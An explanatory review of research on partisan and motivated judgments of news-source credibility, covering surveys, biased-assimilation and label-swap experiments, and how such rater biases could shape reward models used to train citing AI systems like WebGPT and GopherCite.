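# Partisan and Motivated Judgments of Source Credibility, and Their Effect on Human Ratings of AI Answers

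## What a credibility judgment is and how ratings train AI models

Source credibility is how much a person trusts a source to be competent and honest. On political questions, people tend to find a source more credible when it agrees with them, a tendency that psychologists and communication researchers have studied for decades. It is now relevant to how AI models behave, because developers train them partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and many of those answers cite news publishers.

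Suppose a developer asks a Democrat and a Republican to compare two AI answers about whether higher taxes on the wealthy would bring in more revenue. The answers are identical except that one cites the New York Times for its main claim and the other cites Fox News. The Democrat picks the answer that cites the Times, the Republican picks the one that cites Fox News, and neither opens the cited article. Each choice therefore reflects the rater's opinion of the publishers, but the developer records only which answer the rater picked.

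Both people in this example are raters, people whom a developer pays or invites to judge AI answers. They are also partisans, meaning that each identifies with a party or holds a firm position on the disputed issue. A source is congenial to a person when its conclusions or reputation fit that person's political views. Here, the Times is congenial to the Democrat and uncongenial to the Republican.

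Motivated reasoning is reasoning bent toward a conclusion the person wants rather than one the evidence supports. The two votes do not establish that it occurred. The Republican might mark down the Times because they want the tax to fail or because they remember stories the Times got wrong, and the vote would be the same in either case.

Researchers can measure the credibility of a message separately from the credibility of its source. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, then combined the five items into one trust score. Someone could rate an article highly on such a scale while having a low opinion of its publisher.

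### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of partisan bias often run together four claims, all of which could be at work in the tax example.

Agreeing with a conclusion can make its source seem more credible. For example, a reader who has never heard of an economist may think she is competent because they like her conclusion about taxes. A researcher can test this by varying the conclusion, keeping the economist's credentials fixed, and asking readers how competent she seems.

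Another is that a publisher's name changes how people judge its content. A label-swap experiment can test this by keeping the content identical and changing only the publisher named on it. The two tax answers are a small example of a label swap.

The hostile media effect is the tendency of opposing partisans to each see the same neutral report as slanted against their own side. It differs from a dislike of unwelcome conclusions because it can occur even when the report doesn't reach one.

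Finally, people may scrutinize evidence they dislike more closely. For example, a reader might look for flaws in a study with an unwelcome result but accept a study of the same design with a welcome one. Evidence for this has to show the extra effort, either in time spent or in objections raised. Closer scrutiny is a narrower idea than biased assimilation, which means rating evidence as stronger when it supports what one already believes, because people can rate evidence that way without scrutinizing it.

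The differences matter in practice because a developer could hide publishers' names if the names sway raters, but hiding them wouldn't help if raters are reacting to the conclusion.

### How far the parties differ over named outlets

In the United States, where most of the research on these questions comes from, Democrats and Republicans differ widely in which news outlets they trust. For *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), YouGov asked 2,102 adult citizens in May about 48 outlets and calculated each outlet's net trust, which is the share who call its news trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Net trust was higher among Democrats than among Republicans by 73 points for the New York Times and 85 points for CNN, while for Fox News it was 85 points higher among Republicans. Only 10 of the 48 outlets had positive net trust in both parties, and many of those 10, such as Forbes and the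 Wall Street Journal, are known for business or financial news.

Net scores make gaps look large because trust raises an outlet's score and distrust lowers it. Plain percentages are easier to picture. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,482 adults in March 2025 for *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*. It asked respondents whether they trusted each outlet they had heard of as a source of news and, if not, whether they distrusted it. FOX6's *Republicans and Democrats differ on media sources they trust, study finds* adds some figures from the same survey. In the table, each party includes the independents who lean toward it.

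| Outlet | Democrats: trust | Democrats: distrust | Republicans: trust | Republicans: distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 58% | 14% | 21% | 58% |
| Fox News | 19% | 64% | 56% | 21% |
| PBS | 59% | 4% | 23% | 26% |

About a fifth of Republicans trust CNN, about a fifth of Democrats trust Fox News, and about a fifth of Republicans distrust Fox News. A rater's party is therefore a good but far from certain guide to what the rater thinks of a publisher. YouGov also found that Democrats were more likely to trust than distrust 42 of the 48 outlets, while Republicans were more likely to trust than distrust only 15. If these attitudes carry over into ratings, a citation to a typical national outlet will please Democratic raters more often than Republican ones.

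Questions about the news media as a whole produce smaller gaps, and the level of trust depends heavily on the wording. In September 2026, 50% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, as Fischer reported in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that in the same month, 73% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expressed a lot of or some trust in information from national news organizations.

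These attitudes can also change quickly. Gallup's Republican figure had been 8% a year earlier. In the Pew Research Center series, the gap between the parties was 13 points in early 2016, 43 points in June 2021 and 23 points in September 2026. Trust in a single outlet can shift just as sharply. YouGov recorded a 32-point fall in Democrats' net trust in CBS within one year. A developer who trains a model on old ratings may be training it on outdated reputations.

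Trust in chatbots does not yet divide by party the way trust in traditional media does. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) draws on an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people. More than half of Democrats said they trusted traditional media for political information most of the time or just about always, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans. About one in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents said the same of AI chatbots. Citing a news outlet can therefore split trust in a chatbot's answer by party, even though the chatbot itself has little partisan reputation.

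All these surveys record opinions of a source's name. It would take an experiment to show whether a Republican would rate a particular Times article lower than the same article without the name. The surveys are also a poor guide to other countries, which may have five parties instead of two, or a public broadcaster with most of the audience. Li and Aral list their US-only sample as a limitation because trust in AI may vary considerably across cultures and languages.

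### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. That training does not determine which of many possible replies the model should give to a question. Developers use ratings to train it toward the replies people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this method, used for a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and that could search the web and cite what it found.

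1. The researchers took a question, usually from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. They had models write two answers to it, each with its own references.
3. A rater marked one answer as better than the other, or the two as equally good. This is a pairwise comparison. The team gathered about 21,500 of them.
4. The team used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would rate an answer. Its input is a question and an answer with references, and its output is a single number. The gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, a rule that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.
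5. The original model then wrote answers to fresh questions, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the original model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from its starting point kept it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes too heavily.

Instead of taking the last step, the developer can leave the model as it is, have it write many answers to each question, and keep the one with the highest score. The best version of WebGPT worked this way, choosing among 64 answers, and raters preferred its choices to answers by the team's human demonstrators 56% of the time. Either way, the reward model stands in for the raters on questions they never saw, so a preference it learns from a few thousand comparisons can shape answers on any subject.

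WebGPT's raters could record other judgments, but Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdict in training. A vote for a clearer explanation therefore looked the same in the data as a vote for a better-liked newspaper. The reward model could also distinguish between newspapers, because its input included the references, each stored with the page's title, domain name and quoted extract. If raters consistently favored one publisher, the reward model could in principle learn to give higher scores to answers that showed that publisher's name.

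WebGPT offers little evidence on whether this happens with politics. Its questions were mostly everyday ones, and its browsing tool had a command for skipping a question as controversial. Since 2021, developers have also added other training signals, including evaluations by AI models and automatic checks of code and mathematics. But no automatic check can settle whether an answer about taxes is good, so that still requires somebody's judgment.

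### Why raters see citations and seldom check them

Without references, a rater has to research independently whether an answer is true. Nakano and colleagues had their model collect sources because they considered such research difficult and subjective. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) reduced this work further in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, placed an exact quotation from the source beside each answer, so a rater could read one passage instead of a whole web page.

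The instructions to raters leave much room for opinions about sources. WebGPT's guidance stressed that answers should have trustworthy references, so a rater who favored the more credible publisher was following the instructions. GopherCite's raters first decided whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and then chose the answer they preferred. They were to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any information beyond the quotation to be convinced that the whole answer was true. Nearly all raters will agree about whether a quotation establishes the breed of a cartoon dog, but a passage about taxes that convinces a Democrat may not be enough for a Republican, even though both followed the instruction.

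Menick and colleagues trained only on ratings from people who agreed with the researchers' own preferences on at least 85% of a set of test items. This is a sensible way to screen out careless raters, but on contested political questions it would also tend to select people who share the researchers' idea of a good source.

A quotation shows a rater what the source says, but not whether the passage fairly represents the rest of the page or whether the publisher got the matter right. GopherCite took its sources from Google Search without screening out unreliable ones, and Menick and colleagues found that it sometimes picked misleading evidence even from authoritative material. To catch such cases, raters have to do the research that the quotations were meant to spare them, and a rater paid per comparison has an incentive to skip it.

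Evidence on how often people look at citations comes mainly from experiments with ordinary participants. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate the replies. Some replies carried one citation or five, and some of those citations were random links left over from other people's questions. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number until a web address appeared, which identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether the page supports the answer. Trained raters who are told to verify citations may well do better.

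Unread citations still raised trust. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, although they trusted answers with relevant links more. In a larger experiment with 4,927 participants, Li and Aral found that references raised trust in AI search results equally whether they were valid or invalid.

References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration or taxes on the wealthy. Li and Aral did not establish why. People's views on the last three topics may be too firm for a link to change, or a source may raise trust on one side and lower it on the other, leaving the average almost unchanged. Splitting the data by topic also leaves fewer answers in each comparison, which makes a modest effect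 harder to detect.

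## Judging a source by whether its conclusion is welcome

Suppose someone who opposes higher taxes on the wealthy reads about a study that found such taxes raise a lot of money. They have never heard of the economist who did the study. Their opinion of the economist might form in four steps.

1. The reader learns the conclusion, often before learning how the economist reached it.
2. The conclusion clashes with what the reader believes or would like to be true.
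3. The reader looks harder for flaws than they would in a study with a welcome result. Because nearly every study has flaws, they find some.
4. The reader decides that the study is weak and that the economist is incompetent, dishonest or both.

A supporter of the tax likes the conclusion, so they read on without looking for flaws and decide that the economist is competent. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps, so the evidence for the whole sequence comes from combining several experiments.

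### How opposing sides rate the same study

The best-known test is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one in which the death penalty appeared to deter murder and one in which it did not. One study tracked murder rates over time, while the other compared states with and without the death penalty. Lord and colleagues varied which method produced which result, so a preference for one method couldn't explain why the two sides disagreed.

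The students saw each study's result, then a description of its method and some criticisms. They scored the study from −8 to 8 on how well the researchers had conducted it and how convincing it was. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The table gives the average scores from both experiments.

| Study and question | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
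|---|---|---|---|---|
| For deterrence: how well done | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Against deterrence: how well done | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| For deterrence: how convincing | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Against deterrence: how convincing | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

In both experiments, each side gave higher scores to the study that agreed with it. The gaps were similar, at 1.8 to 3.2 points in 1979 and 2.2 to 4.1 points in the replication. This pattern, called biased assimilation, has held up well. The 1979 opponents of the death penalty still gave both studies negative scores for quality, −0.3 for the one that agreed with them and −2.1 for the other.

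Scientific training doesn't remove the tendency. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, gave research reports to 297 advanced science students and also surveyed practicing scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both the students and the scientists judged a report to be better when it agreed with their existing beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. Pairwise comparisons require an overall judgment, so they may leave more room for a rater's beliefs than narrow questions do.

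Nonpolitical beliefs can also affect how people judge a study. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people state a belief about a study's outcome before reading the report. Those who turned out to be right rated the study's method more highly, and found its results more important and interesting, than those who turned out to be wrong. Expecting a result may be enough to make a study look better, even to someone who doesn't care how it comes out. If so, some of the bias in political experiments may come from expectation rather than desire, which affects whether that bias should be considered irrational.

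### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome results

Lord and colleagues explained the biased ratings by proposing that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically, though the ratings alone don't establish this. Psychologists call such uneven scrutiny motivated skepticism when it stems from what a person wants to be true.

The 1979 results contain a hint of this. Supporters of the death penalty who had seen only the result against deterrence reported becoming 0.7 points less supportive. Once they had also read about the study's method and its critics, they reported that the same study had left them 0.7 points more supportive. Opponents showed the same kind of reversal on the study in favor of deterrence. The details seem to have given both sides reasons to dismiss a result that had at first moved them a little. But the reversal did not recur when Guess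 and Coppock repeated the experiment, because neither side in their sample reported moving toward the unwelcome study even after seeing the result alone.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) measured scrutiny more directly, in a nonpolitical experiment. Decision Science News recounts the procedure in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez said they were testing participants for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color, which was good news for people who thought green meant illness and bad news for the others. People who got bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

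Few participants would have had firm beliefs about their own enzyme levels, so the difference probably came from what they hoped to see. This is stronger evidence of motivation than the death penalty experiments, in which participants' hopes matched their beliefs. However, the participants here thought their health was at stake, and a rater judging an answer about taxes may care much less.

Closer scrutiny catches real errors, but people apply it unevenly. Ding and colleagues found that people seldom check citations. If raters check only the claims they dislike, they will miss most of the mistakes in answers they like.

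### From the study to the person or outlet behind it

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested whether people who dislike a scientist's conclusion still respect the scientist as an expert. They showed a representative sample of Americans the profile of an invented scientist with a doctorate from a leading university and a post at one. Some participants read that the scientist considered a certain risk serious, and others that the same scientist considered it minor. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste and laws on carrying concealed handguns. Participants then said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

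Participants were much more likely to consider a scientist an expert when the scientist took the position common among people who shared the participants' values. The scientist's credentials never changed, so the position made the difference. Two people can therefore both believe in deferring to experts and still disagree about what the experts think, because each mostly counts the scientists who share their view.

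The same thing can happen with a news outlet. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative American sample, people read the transcript of a television news report from an unfamiliar outlet about the December 2010 deal between President Obama and Republican leaders to extend a set of tax cuts. In one version, an analyst from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact called a Democratic senator's claim about the cost completely false. In another, she gave the same verdict on a Republican senator's claim about public opinion. A balanced version included statements from both senators but no verdict on either.

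People found the report more credible and less biased when it fit their existing beliefs, and the balanced version could seem less credible and more biased than the one that agreed with them. People who sincerely want unbiased news may therefore choose an outlet that favors their side. The finding about balance is less certain, because the balanced version left out the fact-check and never mentioned that the analyst worked for PolitiFact, so readers may have rated it lower because it told them less. If balance itself puts people off, an AI answer that presents both sides fairly could lose votes from people on both sides to answers that favor their own.

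Political agreement can affect how people judge a skill unrelated to politics. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had people try to learn by trial and error to sort colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule separated the categories, so participants got about half of the shapes right. Between shapes, they agreed or disagreed with political statements, such as whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four other players, who were actually algorithms. Two players agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one got 80% of the shapes right and the other got 50%.

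Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how competent each player was at sorting shapes. Afterward they sorted more shapes, and for each one they chose which of two players' answers to see. They expected a bonus based on their performance, so they had a reason to choose the better player. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice.

| Player | Competence, first run | Competence, second run | Share of choices, first run | Share of choices, second run |
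|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% right | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Opposed, 80% right | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Opposed, 50% right | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

Political agreement raised a player's competence rating about twice as much as getting 80% of the shapes right instead of 50%. In both runs, participants thought the like-minded player who was right half the time was more competent than the opposed player who was right 80% of the time. In the first run, they also chose to see the like-minded player's answers more often. This difference was smaller in the second run and could have been due to chance.

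Participants took some account of accuracy, rating the better player higher within each pair. But they had seen only 20 shape answers from each player, and had to notice that one player was right about 16 times and another about 10 while also keeping track of everyone's politics. With so little evidence, they may have relied on their general liking for a player. The results also cover only people who had noticed the players' politics, because participants had to pass a test on which players were most similar to them. Only 97 of 154 people passed in the first run and 101 of 186 in the second.

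If the same thing happens with publishers, a rater might distrust a newspaper's gardening article because of the paper's politics. A developer who worried about bias only on political questions would miss this.

### Lower ratings without hardened opinions

Lord and colleagues also reported attitude polarization, in which the two sides moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. By the end, supporters of the death penalty said they had become 1.5 points more supportive, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points more opposed. This finding became as famous as the biased ratings but has held up much less well.

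Much of the difficulty is that the students estimated how much their own views had changed. When Guess and Coppock asked people to do this, they got the same pattern, with even larger shifts. But they report that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after people saw the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies, but the polarization they observed on capital punishment was in self-reported change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished it from cases in which someone with no opinion forms a moderate one, which can look like polarization when results are averaged.

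The original experiment also had no control group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly giving people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. They then asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that capital punishment reduces crime. Among people with moderate initial views, each study in favor of deterrence raised the rating by about 0.25 points and each study against it lowered the rating by about 0.24. People with extreme initial views moved down by 0.31 for each study against deterrence and up by 0.15 for each study in favor, although the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The shifts were small, but liberals, moderates and conservatives all tended to move in the direction of the evidence.

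People can therefore call a study poor and still learn something from it. That is reassuring for public debate but less so for AI training, because developers collect ratings, which don't show whether the rater learned anything. A rater might learn from an answer that cites a study whose conclusion they dislike and still vote against the answer.

Work by Kahan and his co-authors led to a prediction that telling the public about a scientific consensus would only divide people further. In *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, van der Linden (2017) wrote that this prediction has largely failed, though he was a party to the dispute and his verdict isn't neutral. Even if he is right, people may still be quicker to see expertise in a scientist who agrees with them.

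### Whether liberals and conservatives are equally biased

Democrats and Republicans each think the other side is more biased. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this with 951 visitors to a psychology website, then pooled 51 American experiments (18,815 participants) to test whether either side was right. It included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives both judged nearly identical information, altered to suit one side or the other. It left out experiments that measured only people's general attitudes afterward, because evidence can reasonably change those.

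The average bias was 0.245 on the correlation scale, where 0 means that ratings were unrelated to whether the information was congenial and 1 means that they depended entirely on it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of congenial information would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of uncongenial information about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

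The bias varied widely between experiments. Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie almost anywhere between zero and 0.49, which corresponds to 78%. The effect was 0.34 in the 2011 experiment on scientists' credentials and 0.64 in the 1979 death penalty experiment. The latter was the second-highest of the 51, probably in part because the experiment included only students with strong views, so it is a poor guide to how an average rater would behave. Even the overall average of 0.245 may be too high, since the nine unpublished studies averaged 0.14 and the published ones 0.27, although the usual statistical check for missing studies showed no sign of a problem.

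Bias was about as large in experiments that varied the content of the information (0.24) as in those that varied which political side it came from (0.25). The sources were usually parties and politicians, so these figures don't establish how much a news publisher's name matters.

Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, at 0.235 and 0.255. Within experiments, the average difference between them was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. A large general difference is therefore unlikely on the topics that researchers have studied.

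Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, objected that the choice of topics could have produced this result. Most of the researchers wanted to demonstrate partisan bias in general, so they had reason to pick issues on which both sides hold strong, opposing views, such as the death penalty, and may have passed over issues on which one side is much more biased. The average bias in their experiments could then be equal for both sides even if the two sides differ across politics as a whole. Baron and Jost also argued that judging new evidence by one's prior beliefs can be rational, in which case the experiments don't measure bias on either side.

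In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied that the experiments covered many of the most contentious issues in American politics, including abortion, immigration, health care and global warming. He also argued that a fair comparison needs issues that matter to both sides, because people have little reason to be biased about things they don't care about. Even on such issues, one party's supporters could show more bias than the other's, for example by following their party instead of judging a policy on its content. Few of the researchers had set out to compare liberals with conservatives, so they had little reason to bias the comparison. Ditto conceded that he had no evidence that the topics were representative of all political issues, and he did not consider the question settled.

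The reply makes it seem unlikely that researchers hid a large, general difference between the sides. But individual results suggest that the sides aren't equally biased on each issue. In one experiment on gun control that Ditto and colleagues included, conservatives showed a bias of 0.35 and liberals only 0.07. In another, with 78 people on each side, liberals showed a bias of 0.27 while conservatives scored −0.25, meaning they rated the uncongenial evidence more highly. A developer can't assume that Democratic and Republican raters' biases will cancel out on a particular question just because they are about equal on average.

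## Swapping the publisher's name on identical news

Label-swap experiments can test how much a news outlet's name matters, which the experiments on parties and politicians left open. Researchers give all participants the same news text, randomly choose which outlet's name each one sees on it, and ask them to rate the text for accuracy, bias or trustworthiness. They usually show some participants the text with no name.

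Researchers randomly assign the name each reader sees, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference in ratings too large to be luck must come from the name. If the name Fox News lowers Democrats' average rating of an article by 0.5 points and raises Republicans' by 0.3, it shifts the parties' ratings by 0.8 points relative to each other. To measure this shift, researchers need a group that sees no name, because Democrats and Republicans may already disagree about the article itself.

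A label swap can't show whether an outlet deserves its reputation, or why a reader relied on its name. Participants also rate text the researchers give them, whereas in daily life people mostly read outlets they have chosen.

### Names and perceived slant

In an experiment published in 2007, the political scientist Joel Turner showed undergraduates five stories from CNN and Fox News and told them the stories had aired on one network or the other. A control group saw the same stories with no network named. According to Good Authority's *“Fair and Balanced” Perceptions of TV News Coverage?* (2008), the CNN label made the stories seem more liberal to students than they seemed to the control group, and the Fox News label made them seem more conservative. The effect was strongest among students who didn't share the network's supposed politics. Conservatives saw the most liberal bias in stories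 labeled CNN, and liberals saw the most conservative bias in stories labeled Fox News.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Baum and Gussin (2008) gave people a balanced report about the 2004 presidential election and said it came from CNN, Fox or a fictional station. The fictional station is a useful comparison because it looks like a normal source but has no reputation. According to *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2019), people who read the report under Fox's name thought it was more favorable to George W. Bush, relative to John Kerry, than people who read the same words under CNN's name.

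Both experiments asked about slant, which a network's reputation should affect most, because someone who can't tell which way a report leans may reasonably guess from the name. But a conservative can think a CNN report leans left and still believe its facts, so these results don't show that the name makes people trust the report less.

### Names and trust in the content

The largest effects on trust come from Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018). Gallup built a website that collected recent articles on politics, economics and science from seven outlets every day. Gallup invited 25,000 members of its survey panel to rate articles for trustworthiness from 1 to 5 over four weeks, and 3,432 of them did. It randomly assigned people to see each article's real source or no source, and to see the article with or without its picture. The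 experiment hid outlets' names from some readers but never put one outlet's name on another's article.

Among people who saw no pictures, showing the source lowered average trust only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.08, because much larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The table gives the averages by party for four of the outlets, again without pictures.

| Outlet | Democrats: name hidden | Democrats: name shown | Republicans: name hidden | Republicans: name shown |
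|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| Breitbart News | 2.70 | 1.22 | 2.83 | 3.63 |

Democrats and Republicans trusted Fox News articles about equally when they couldn't see the publisher's name, and differed by 1.85 points when they could. Their trust in New York Times articles differed by a full point even without the name, so the content must have mattered too, and showing the name roughly doubled that gap.

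These figures may exaggerate the effect. Only about one in seven of the people invited rated anything, and they chose which articles to rate. A Democrat who could see the name Fox News might have opened an article expecting to dislike it, while one who couldn't might have picked a different article, so the two groups may not have judged the same texts. Democrats' average for one small right-wing site was 0.86 on a scale that starts at 1, which suggests that the party figures are statistical estimates or contain an error. Fox News and the New York Times were the only publishers whose names had a statistically significant effect on both parties both with and without pictures.

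A more tightly controlled experiment found a much smaller effect. In July 2017, Clayton and colleagues showed 3,932 people recruited online a three-sentence excerpt about health care reform, under a CNN header, a Fox News header or no header. The first two sentences were always the same. The third either correctly stated that under new bills in Congress young adults could stay on their parents' insurance until they were 26, or falsely stated that they would lose it at 18. Everyone then rated the accuracy of the false claim on a scale from 1 to 4.

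People who had read the false version were much more likely to believe the claim, whichever network's name they saw. The only detectable effect of the names was that reading the false version raised Democrats' belief in the claim by 0.20 points less when the excerpt carried Fox News's name than when it carried no name. This effect wasn't significantly different from the effect among Republicans. CNN's name had no significant effect on how much Republicans believed the false version.

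Clayton and colleagues chose a policy popular with both Democrats and Republicans, so that only the network's name could divide them. But this gave participants little reason to care which version was true. Some may have taken the question as a check on whether they had read the excerpt. The researchers raise this possibility, though they cite evidence that online workers don't usually answer that way.

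*Source Information Affects Interpretations of the News across Multiple Age Groups* (2021) describes a fuller swap, in which 581 students and online workers rated 50 unfamiliar headlines from 1 (definitely fake news) to 5 (definitely real news). The researchers rotated the names so that each headline appeared equally often under the New York Times, Fox News, Breitbart, the left-wing site Occupy Democrats, and with no outlet named. The effect of an outlet's name depended only weakly on the reader's party. The combination of party and outlet accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings left after setting aside other factors (partial eta squared of 0.011).

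Democrats rated headlines attributed to the New York Times 0.18 points higher than Republicans did. But they also rated headlines with no outlet about 0.12 points higher, so the Times's name may have widened the gap by only about 0.06 points. The parties didn't differ significantly in their ratings of headlines attributed to Fox News and Breitbart.

The same researchers asked another 202 people how much they trusted the outlets themselves, also on a five-point scale. Democrats trusted CNN 1.2 points more than Republicans did, and Fox News 1.3 points less. People can therefore disagree strongly about outlets but only slightly about the headlines attributed to them. The headlines covered a wide range of topics, including nonpolitical ones, which may have kept the effect small.

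Pew Research Center found a similar pattern when it attached outlets' names to statements and asked people which were factual. Members of both parties were more likely to call a statement factual if it appealed to their side, regardless of the outlet. Fox News was the only outlet whose name made a difference, and the difference was modest. Republicans correctly classified factual statements attributed to Fox News 77% of the time, more often than Democrats did.

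### Why a name matters only sometimes

In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) propose that these results are uneven because a publisher's name changes a reader's judgment only when it conflicts with the impression the headline has already made. A ridiculous headline, for example, looks false with or without a disreputable publisher's name. The table shows how learning the publisher's name should change a headline's accuracy rating.

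| | Trusted publisher | Distrusted publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible headline | Little change | Rating falls |
| Implausible headline | Rating rises | Little change |

They arrived at this idea after two experiments in which showing the publisher's name seemed to have no effect. In the first, 562 people rated the accuracy of 24 real social media headlines, half true and half false. Some saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small gray text, and others saw both the address and a large logo. People in all three groups were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones. A second experiment with 1,845 people compared the gray text with the logo, and again there was no difference.

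Dias and colleagues then tested whether headlines that people found plausible without seeing the publisher's name came from publishers that other people trusted. Across the original 24 headlines, plausibility and trust correlated at 0.73. Across 600 headlines from 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, the correlation was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. The publisher's name therefore often confirmed what readers already thought of the headline. Most of the exceptions were plausible headlines from distrusted sites, since trusted outlets published few implausible ones.

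In the direct test of the explanation, 2,007 people each rated 30 headlines with or without the publisher's web address. Naming a hyperpartisan or fake-news site lowered the ratings of plausible headlines but had little effect on implausible ones. Naming a mainstream outlet raised the ratings of implausible headlines but had little effect on plausible ones. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of the name was −0.42 for hyperpartisan and fake-news sites and −0.37 for mainstream outlets. Both are moderate, so plausibility explains only part of why names affect some headlines more than others.

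The explanation fits Gallup/Knight Foundation's results if a mismatch depends on the reader. Democrats gave Fox News articles a middling 3.26 before they knew the source, so learning the name gave them a reason to distrust articles that had seemed acceptable. Republicans started from almost the same rating, but the name gave them a reason to trust the articles. In the experiments by Dias and colleagues, by contrast, the distrusted publishers were hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, which people on average trusted less than mainstream outlets. Naming a well-known outlet that only one party trusts can lower one side's ratings while raising the other's, and these changes may cancel out in an average.

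Dias and colleagues tested for party differences and found none, even for a Fox News headline that Trump and Clinton supporters might have been expected to judge differently. But they compared people who saw a large logo with people who saw the web address in small gray text. Because both groups could see the publisher, the comparison can't rule out a difference between seeing the name and not seeing it.

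The explanation fits the health care experiment less well. The false sentence was plausible enough to convince many people, and Republicans tend to distrust CNN, so CNN's name should have made them more skeptical. Readers may have hardly noticed the header, or a dull sentence about insurance may have given them no reason to think about the network's politics.

AI answers tend to be fluent and plausible. If raters treat them as people treated the headlines, citing a distrusted publisher will usually lower an answer's rating more than citing a trusted one will raise it.

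Marking down a plausible claim because of its publisher can also be a mistake. Dias and colleagues fact-checked 120 headlines that people had found plausible but that came from hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. Of these, 65 were entirely true, 34 contained some falsehood, and the researchers couldn't settle the other 21. Among the settled headlines, readers who judged by the publisher's name would have doubted about two true ones for every one that contained a falsehood. A rater could be right that a site is generally unreliable and still be wrong to reject a particular claim that an AI answer takes from it.

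### From ratings to choices

A publisher's name may determine which of two headlines a person picks even if it barely changes how people rate a headline. *The Effect of Brand Attribution on Partisan News Consumption*, a 2024 poster by Ty Longmire-Monford and Chuck Howard, summarizes five experiments on such choices. In the first, 409 people saw pairs of real headlines about the same news story, one from CNN and one from Fox News. When the networks' names were visible, liberals leaned toward CNN's headlines and conservatives toward Fox's. Removing the names eliminated this pattern, and a second experiment confirmed the result.

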